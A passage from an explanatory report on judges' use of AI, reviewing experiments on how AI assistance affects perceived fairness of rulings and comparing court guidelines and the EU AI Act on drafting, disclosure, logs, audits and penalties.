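Consulting the tool lowered ratings by less than a tenth of a point on the two five-point scales. These scales may understate the effect because most of their questions are about judges in general, and one story is unlikely to change anyone's opinion of all judges. Relative to the spread of the answers, the effect was about twice as large when participants chose words such as "honesty" or "biased" to fit the story.

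The evidence on race is mixed. Fine and colleagues write that Black participants showed more trust in AI-assisted decisions, but their figures mainly show that Black participants rated judges slightly higher overall. AI's effect on legitimacy ratings did not differ significantly by race. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude studies, describes a 2024 American study in which racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than others did. That finding is compatible with the result for Black liberals in the follow-up, because someone who distrusts human judges may mind an AI judge less and also find a human reviewer less reassuring.

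### What an explanation adds

LLMs could give every losing party an explanation written for their own case. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested the value of such explanations with 4,250 people in Germany. The decisions came from public authorities, not courts, and concerned an asylum seeker wanting to move closer to his sister, a mother wanting a daycare place, and a student applying for a master's program. The decision letters were either signed by an official or stated that a system had made the decision automatically.

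The shortest letter told the mother only that she would not get a place, while other versions added an explanation. The table shows how much each type of explanation raised fairness ratings on a seven-point scale, averaged over the three cases.

| Explanation | Example for the mother | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | The authority followed the applicable regulations | +0.39 | +0.30 |
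| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centers | +0.34 | +0.48 |
| What would have changed the result | She might have got a place at a center farther away | +0.74 | +1.10 |
| Why she was unsuccessful | Her chosen centers have no free places | +0.82 | +1.22 |

Individual explanations helped automated decisions more than human ones. They reduced the gap between the two to about 0.2 points, less than half the gap with the other letters. The gap almost disappeared for the university application but remained clearer for daycare.

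This is encouraging for AI drafting, but even the empty explanation made decisions seem fairer, and participants could not check whether any of the explanations were true. A false but specific explanation might have worked just as well.

### When the judge and the AI disagree

Two Japanese experiments tested whether people follow an AI's opinion, which is different from considering it fair. Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, asked 1,735 people to act as jurors in the trial of a woman who had strangled her husband in his sleep. In one version he had regularly abused her, and in the other he was chronically ill and she was fed up with him. The judge recommended prison and the AI a suspended sentence, or the reverse. Participants then answered on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

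Participants in the first experiment did not favor the judge's recommendation over the AI's. They were more lenient toward the abused wife, whether the judge or the AI recommended leniency. A second experiment, with 1,731 people and a defendant who had killed his terminally ill mother, also found no preference between the judge and the AI.

Watamura and colleagues conclude that jurors do not inherently avoid algorithmic judgments. But participants may instead have ignored both recommendations and decided from the facts. The results fit either explanation, because everyone received two conflicting recommendations and nobody decided without advice. Real lay judges in Japan also deliberate with professional judges, who have more influence in a discussion than in one line of text.

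### Readers with nothing at stake

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and rate. Because researchers assign the versions at random, they can attribute differences in ratings to the story rather than to who read it. Having John lose every time also makes sense, since courts most need the losing side to accept their decisions.

But reading about someone losing a case is very different from losing one yourself. In the 2022 experiments by Chen and colleagues, about a fifth of participants could not correctly recall whether the person in the vignette had had a hearing, which a real litigant would certainly remember. Vignettes also tell readers things that litigants rarely learn, such as whether the judge's review was brief.

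The 2022 results may also be out of date, because they were collected before ChatGPT existed. In the follow-up, the algorithm recommended an outcome, and people might be more comfortable with a judge who decides first and then has a model write the reasons, as in Shenzhen.

People's answers to surveys about fairness depend on which use of AI the question describes. A 2018 Pew Research Center survey, summarized in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, found that 42% of Americans considered risk scores acceptable in parole decisions and 56% did not. Barysė and Sarel asked about four stages of judging and found that people generally considered algorithms fairest for gathering information. That seems reasonable, but information gathering is also the stage where a summary that omits Tom's message does harm.

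Zhang and Xu list research in which over 70% of court users supported AI for auxiliary tasks. Support for help with paperwork is weak evidence of how people would feel on learning that a model had drafted the judgment against them. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), a study of public opinion, one respondent wrote of AI, "I would never rely on it in a legal dispute", while another saw it as a way to find overlooked points. Both were writing about legal help in general, not about judges.

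A court could get better evidence from its own litigants. In a randomized trial of AI drafts, it could tell the parties whether the judge had used one and ask them how fair the procedure was. It could also compare how many losing parties in each group paid without enforcement. The court should analyze winners' and losers' answers separately, because people who get their money back are likely to be satisfied with almost any procedure.

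### Whether disclosure costs trust

A judge may worry that disclosing AI use will make people trust the decision less. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to rate a legal decision attributed to a human judge, an AI judge, or both together. Participants rated the AI judge lower on the fairness of the procedure and on how it treated people, but rated the joint decision much like the human one. However, if the three groups were of equal size, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Fine and colleagues measured on their five-point scales.

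Together, the experiments suggest that disclosing the use of AI reduces perceived fairness only slightly as long as a human judge clearly makes the decision. The reduction is larger if the judge seems to have left the decision to the AI. Fine and colleagues also found that people who thought judges trusted AI tended to trust it more themselves. They infer that judges' endorsement influences public trust, but people may just assume that judges share their opinion.

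These experiments compare judges who use AI with judges who do not. A judge who has already used AI must instead choose whether to disclose it. Suppose disclosure lowers the judge's rating by 0.08 points, as on the legitimacy scale, and the public discovers one in 20 hidden uses. Silence would then protect the judge's own rating better on average, unless discovery lowered it by more than 1.6 points. But a scandal could also reduce trust in judges who had hidden nothing. Individual judges may therefore be tempted to stay silent even when openness would be better for the courts as a whole.

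### Approval of a flawed procedure

All these ratings measure sociological legitimacy (whether people accept a decision), not moral legitimacy (whether it deserves their acceptance). The two can differ widely. For example, people gave higher ratings to brief reviews and empty explanations, even though both offered the losing side very little protection.

In their 2022 article, Chen and colleagues treat the fairness gap as a possible, but not necessarily decisive, reason to prefer human judges. They also accept that it could be right to reject robot judges for other moral reasons, such as racial bias, even if the public considered them fair.

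Public opinion still matters, because people live under the courts' decisions and may comply less if they think the courts are unfair. But it is a better guide when people know how a procedure works. People who approve of a judge's brief review of an AI draft may assume that the judge would notice a serious mistake. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants how many planted errors judges had caught in a review of that length. If approval fell sharply, the original ratings would have depended on a false belief about how well such a review catches mistakes.

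People's doubts about AI may also be mistaken. Participants doubted the algorithm's accuracy even though the story presented it as highly competent, and they might change their minds if they saw its actual record.

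## The rules courts have set for judges who use AI

Almost every court system with rules on generative AI requires a human judge to decide the case. The rules differ mainly in whether a model may help write the reasons. Most are guidelines without penalties, and many came after judges had begun using AI on their own. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44% of the judges, prosecutors and lawyers surveyed had used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines or offered training.

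### Courts that keep AI out of the reasons

The Supreme Court of New South Wales has one of the strictest policies. Under its *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges*, issued in November 2024, judges should not use generative AI to formulate reasons for judgment or to analyze evidence in preparation for them, and should not submit any part of a draft judgment to it, even for proofreading. They may use it for secondary legal research if they check the results closely, and they should require their staff to disclose any use of it to them.

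The ban on proofreading rules out harmless corrections, such as fixing a comma, but it also prevents small edits that can change the law. Suppose Maria's judge writes that a message naming no sum "cannot by itself prove payment", and a model shortens this to "cannot prove payment". A later debtor with a similar message and a bank statement could then lose. A judge who compares the two versions would see the change, so a court could allow proofreading as long as the software marks every edit.

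In the neighboring state of Victoria, the Supreme Court's guidelines of May 2026 forbid judges to use generative AI for decision-making but permit proofreading, summaries, chronologies and help with research. For work on cases, judges and staff may use only tools that the court has approved. The guidelines do not settle whether a judge who has already decided a case may have a model draft the reasons. The court was clearer in an earlier statement, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, that its judges did not use AI to prepare reasons.

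Quebec's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Quebec and municipal courts agreed on joint guidelines in August 2026, a few months after a newspaper reported that a judgment had cited nonexistent cases. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* advises against using AI for legal reasoning, assessing evidence, choosing the outcome or writing the reasons. Judges may use it to correct or translate texts they have written, except draft judgments. CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) mentions the permission but not the exception.

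The guidelines still allow some AI-written text in a Quebec judgment. A judge may base the descriptive part of her text on a purely descriptive AI summary of testimony or a document, once she has checked the summary fully and made it her own. AI may help report what someone said or wrote, but only the judge may choose what is relevant, decisive or credible.

This line is hard to follow because any summary leaves something out. Omitting Tom's text message in effect treats it as irrelevant, even if the judge asked the model only for a description. The duty to check the summary against the source helps if she looks for missing material as well as false statements.

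The confidentiality rules further limit how judges may use AI. Judges should not give a model identifying data, notes on a pending case or anything the law protects. An optional self-assessment form attached to the guidelines warns that these categories cover nearly all the material from a judge's deliberations. If the judge must remove every identifying detail from Tom's testimony before a model can summarize it, she may find it quicker to write the summary herself.

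On the form, the judge also states whether she worked out her own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of that analysis. This is a sensible precaution against anchoring, but she can ignore the form, and the guidelines are only recommendations. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains that the guidelines list prohibitions without telling judges how to use AI properly.

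The Superior Court of Québec had already tried supervised use. Its *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) explains that by 2024 several judges were using AI privately, without oversight. The court therefore ran a pilot from December 2025 to March 2026 with 22 volunteer judges, about 11% of its bench, according to its *Evaluation Report Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026). At the end of August, however, Quebec's judges still had no approved tool. Those who had found AI useful must now stop using it, keep to the narrow permitted uses or quietly ignore the advice.

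### Courts that rely on the judge's responsibility

England and Wales give judges more freedom. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) calls generative AI a "potentially useful secondary tool" and makes judges personally responsible for everything produced in their name. Judges generally do not have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, but they must always read the underlying documents.

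The duty to read is one of the most useful rules in these texts because it helps judges notice what a summary left out, but nobody checks whether they follow it.

The guidance also recommends against using AI for legal analysis, on the ground that public chatbots do not produce convincing analysis. GPT-5's perfect score in the simple car accident case suggests that this reason is becoming outdated. A more lasting reason for caution is that judges may find mistakes harder to spot when the analysis is convincing.

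In October 2026, the judiciary added a *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which calls the judiciary's approach "cautious but positive". According to Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not decide outcomes or replace judges' reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. A steering group reviews each new product or use. Its chair is Colin Birss, the judge who put ChatGPT's summary of an area of law into a judgment in 2023.

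It is unclear whether these rules would allow the method used in Shenzhen, because a model that writes reasons for a judge's decision supplies part of the reasoning. The English pilots have covered tasks such as summaries, transcripts, chronologies and plain-language versions, so the courts may not have to settle this soon.

American federal judges have had interim guidance on AI since July 31, 2025. The judiciary has not published it, but the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025) described its main points in a letter to Senator Grassley. The guidance cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI and recommends "extreme caution" with novel legal questions. Under the guidance, users should independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose its use, and to whom. Courts should consider defining the tasks for which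 judges and staff may use locally approved tools.

Keeping such guidance secret is hard to justify, because it contains general suggestions and a litigant who cannot read them cannot tell whether a judge followed them. The English judiciary publishes its guidance to promote transparency and public confidence.

Practice in the federal courts varies widely. Each of the 94 districts is responsible for its own policy, according to Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), a Northwestern University survey of federal judges, found that one in three permitted AI in their chambers and one in four had no official policy. More national guidance may follow within a year. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site citing Reuters, reports that a judicial task force has identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations.

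State courts have their own rules. New York's interim policy, announced in the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025), covers the whole state court system. Law360's *NY State Courts Release AI Rules For Judges, Staff* reports that the seven-page policy applies to judges and other employees and specifies which kinds of models they may use. In Texas, guidance in Texas Bar Practice's *Potential Judicial Uses for AI or Generative AI* (2025) allows AI to help draft routine administrative orders.

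California Courts (2025) describe a model policy that requires a disclosure or watermark when AI generates a substantial portion of written work for the public. A separate standard governs how California judges use AI in deciding cases, including in written judgments, and it recommends only that they consider disclosure.

Rules for judges can also fail to cover the staff who use the tools. A clerk used AI in the Mississippi case, and an intern did in the New Jersey case. In Canadian Lawyer's survey of Canadian courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, only three courts said they had rules on law clerks' use of generative AI. Requiring staff to tell the judge when they use AI, as New South Wales does, is an easy remedy, though it would not have stopped the intern, who broke an existing ban.

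### Courts that allow drafting under conditions

Brazil's rules are the clearest in allowing AI-assisted drafting. The National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises most of the country's courts, issued them as a binding resolution (615/2025). The resolution classifies AI systems by risk and bans the highest-risk class, which includes systems that use people's personality or behavior to predict reoffending as a basis for a judicial decision. The ban would probably cover COMPAS.

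High-risk systems include those that evaluate evidence or reach conclusions about how the law applies to the facts of a case. Courts may use these, but must audit and monitor them. Low-risk systems include those that write supporting text for a decision, as long as the judge gives the instructions, supervises the work and settles the final version.

The same tool can belong to both classes. If Maria's judge tells a model to explain why Tom's message does not prove payment, the model supports the judge's writing. If the judge uploads the file and asks for a judgment, the model also has to weigh the evidence and apply the law. A court has to classify the tool before knowing which request a judge will make. The court could avoid this problem by building a tool that accepts only the first kind of request.

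Brazilian judges may choose whether to mention in a decision that AI helped write it, but the court's system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits. This is a good compromise because it gives a later reviewer a place to start without exposing the judge's deliberations. However, the system cannot record what a judge does in a private chatbot account.

European guidelines take a more gradual approach. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) is part of the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the EU. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) cites a survey of CEPEJ member states in which 46% of the 33 respondents confirmed that their courts used generative AI. The uses they mentioned most often were summaries and other editorial help.

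The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) says everyone should have access to a human judge. It says AI output should never bind judges, and judges should not have to justify departing from it. It also says the parties should have a right to know which parts of a decision were made with help from AI, and the state should be liable if an AI system causes harm.

CEPEJ recommends introducing AI in phases. Courts would first use it for administrative work such as extracting names, dates and amounts. In the second phase, AI could help draft routine orders. It would propose drafts that incorporate the relevant case law only in the last part of the third phase, and only in highly standardized procedures. Each step in that phase requires good results from earlier steps and a plan for reversing course.

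The pilots should cover cases such as payment orders and small claims in which all the evidence is documentary. This would exclude Maria's claim, because the judge has to decide whether to believe Tom. If Tom had never responded, a claim over the same loan could be suitable. Whether the court has to assess a witness is a better dividing line than the amount at stake alone.

Some of CEPEJ's recommendations are hard to combine. It says judges should be able to opt out of AI suggestions, but also that procedural law should determine when the system runs, without the judge having to activate it. CEPEJ would also allow only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. Taken literally, this excludes current LLMs, because their written reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. A court following the guidelines would have to interpret this requirement loosely or do without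 LLMs.

China's national rules let AI do more, but they also reserve the decision for a judge. The Supreme People's Court stated in a December 2022 opinion that AI may only assist judges and must not replace them, however far the technology advances. Judges may use its output only as a reference, remain responsible for the decision and can stop using AI at any time. If Ferrari and colleagues are right, some Chinese judges must explain in writing why they disagree with an AI ruling, which makes it harder to disregard. CEPEJ would forbid such a requirement.

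UNESCO published guidelines for courts and tribunals in December 2025, with 15 principles that include human oversight, information security and auditability. The guidelines are not binding, but courts without their own rules can use them as a starting point. A court that adopts them still has to decide whether a judge may sign reasons that a model wrote.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act does not list AI judges among its prohibited practices, although people sometimes claim that it bans them. CEPEJ notes that the Act treats AI for judges as high-risk but does not prohibit it outright. One of the Act's recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law's purpose, states that AI may support judges but should not replace them and that a human must make the final decision. Recitals help courts interpret the Act, but they do not create a prohibition on their own.

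Other laws may still prevent a court from handing a case over entirely to AI. These include national constitutions, the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees the right to a fair trial, and EU data protection law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

The high-risk class covers systems intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific set of facts. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover purely ancillary tasks, such as anonymizing judgments, that do not affect the administration of justice in individual cases.

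The Act also exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, for example because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed or only prepare for an assessment. A proofreading tool would probably qualify. A model that writes reasons for Maria's judge probably would not, because it applies the law to the facts even if the judge has chosen the outcome. Summaries are harder to classify because they look like preparation, but omitting Tom's message from one could change the result. The provider, meaning the company or body that supplies the system, first assesses whether the exemption applies and must document its assessment.

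Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, test accuracy and design the system so that people can oversee it. The design must also help users stay aware of automation bias. Providers check their own compliance before selling a judicial tool and do not need approval from an outside body.

Courts that use such a system must also assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. As public bodies, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and someone in Tom's position may be able to demand an explanation of its role.

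When a judge uses an ordinary chatbot, its developer may never have intended it for judicial work, so it may not meet any of these requirements. Anyone who changes a general system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's duties. A court that adopts a chatbot for drafting could therefore become responsible for tests and documents that it has no practical way to provide.

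These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a postponement, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027. On that timetable, European courts can introduce drafting tools without being subject to these duties for another year. The postponement does not affect the right to a fair trial or data protection law.

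### Which safeguards work

The table compares the main safeguards by the failures they are meant to prevent.

| Safeguard | Where the rules include it | Failure it addresses | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human decision | All the regimes above | A model decides the case | Usually only the judge |
| Verification | Nearly all | Invented cases, wrong facts | The judge, then the parties and appeal courts |
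| Approved tools | England and Wales, Victoria, New York, CEPEJ; preferred in Brazil | Leaks, unreliable software, outside influence | Court administrators |
| Disclosure to the parties | CEPEJ, EU AI Act; optional in Brazil and US federal courts | Use that nobody can challenge | Hardly anyone |
| Logs | Brazil, CEPEJ, EU AI Act | Missing evidence of what happened | Court administrators and auditors |
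| Audits or tests of the tool | England and Wales, Brazil, CEPEJ, EU AI Act | Bias, errors, changes in the model | Courts, auditors or the provider |
| Penalties | EU AI Act; otherwise mostly general disciplinary rules | Careless or dishonest use | Regulators and disciplinary bodies |

A rule that a human must decide is hard to enforce. Pakistani judges sometimes handed substantive work to JudgeGPT, and no comparable study shows whether a written prohibition would make this rarer. Software that drafts only after the judge enters a decision could enforce the rule better than a guideline, but a careless judge could still enter the first outcome that occurred to her.

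Verification works best against invented citations because anyone can check whether a case exists, but a court has to make sure someone does. The corrected Mississippi order still cited a nonexistent decision. Most verification rules do not cover omissions, although the English duty to read the documents does. Reading them takes up some of the time AI was supposed to save.

Approving tools in advance lets a court examine confidentiality and reliability once for all its judges. Disabling web access, as England and Wales require, stops a model from adding facts from the internet that neither party has seen. The English pilots measured how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. Publishing those results would let other courts assess whether the approved tools are good enough. If the approved tools are much worse than public chatbots, some judges will probably go back to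 using the chatbots in private.

Disclosure depends largely on the judge's honesty, because nobody can reliably tell from a text whether AI wrote it. The experiments on public opinion suggest that disclosing a judge's use of AI reduces trust only slightly. But a notice that AI "assisted" would not help Tom much. He needs to know whether it corrected the spelling or proposed ruling against him, so CEPEJ's right to know which elements AI assisted is better than a general label.

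Automatic logs are more dependable than a judge's memory. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would have been long enough in the Mississippi and New Jersey cases, where the judges explained the errors within four months. But a log that records only that a judge opened the drafting tool on a certain day shows almost nothing about who chose the outcome. No court seems to have published an analysis of its drafting logs.

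Audits have the strongest experimental support as a way to find problems, such as the biases in models that sentenced Chinese defendants. But an audit doesn't remove the biases it finds, and it can go out of date if the supplier changes the model without notice. The rules would be stronger if they required a new test after every update and let the court switch off any tool that failed.

Penalties have not worked well so far, at least for lawyers. Courts have fined lawyers for fabricated citations since 2023, but Charlotin's database roughly tripled in size between 2025 and October 2026. The fines may still have prevented some cases, because over that period more people were using AI and more were looking for its errors. The guidelines for judges in Quebec, New South Wales, and England and Wales contain no specific penalty.

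Punishing judges is also more delicate than punishing lawyers, because a government that controlled the penalties could use them to pressure judges. The EU AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for companies that break its rules on high-risk systems, but lets each country decide whether public bodies can be fined. Disciplinary bodies independent of the government are better placed to deal with a judge who repeatedly signs AI drafts without reading them.

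None of these penalties would compensate someone who lost their case because of a bad draft. CEPEJ proposes making the state liable for such harm, which would let people claim compensation without having to work out whether the judge, the court or the software company was at fault. Tom would still have to show, without a receipt, that the judgment was wrong about the €1,500.
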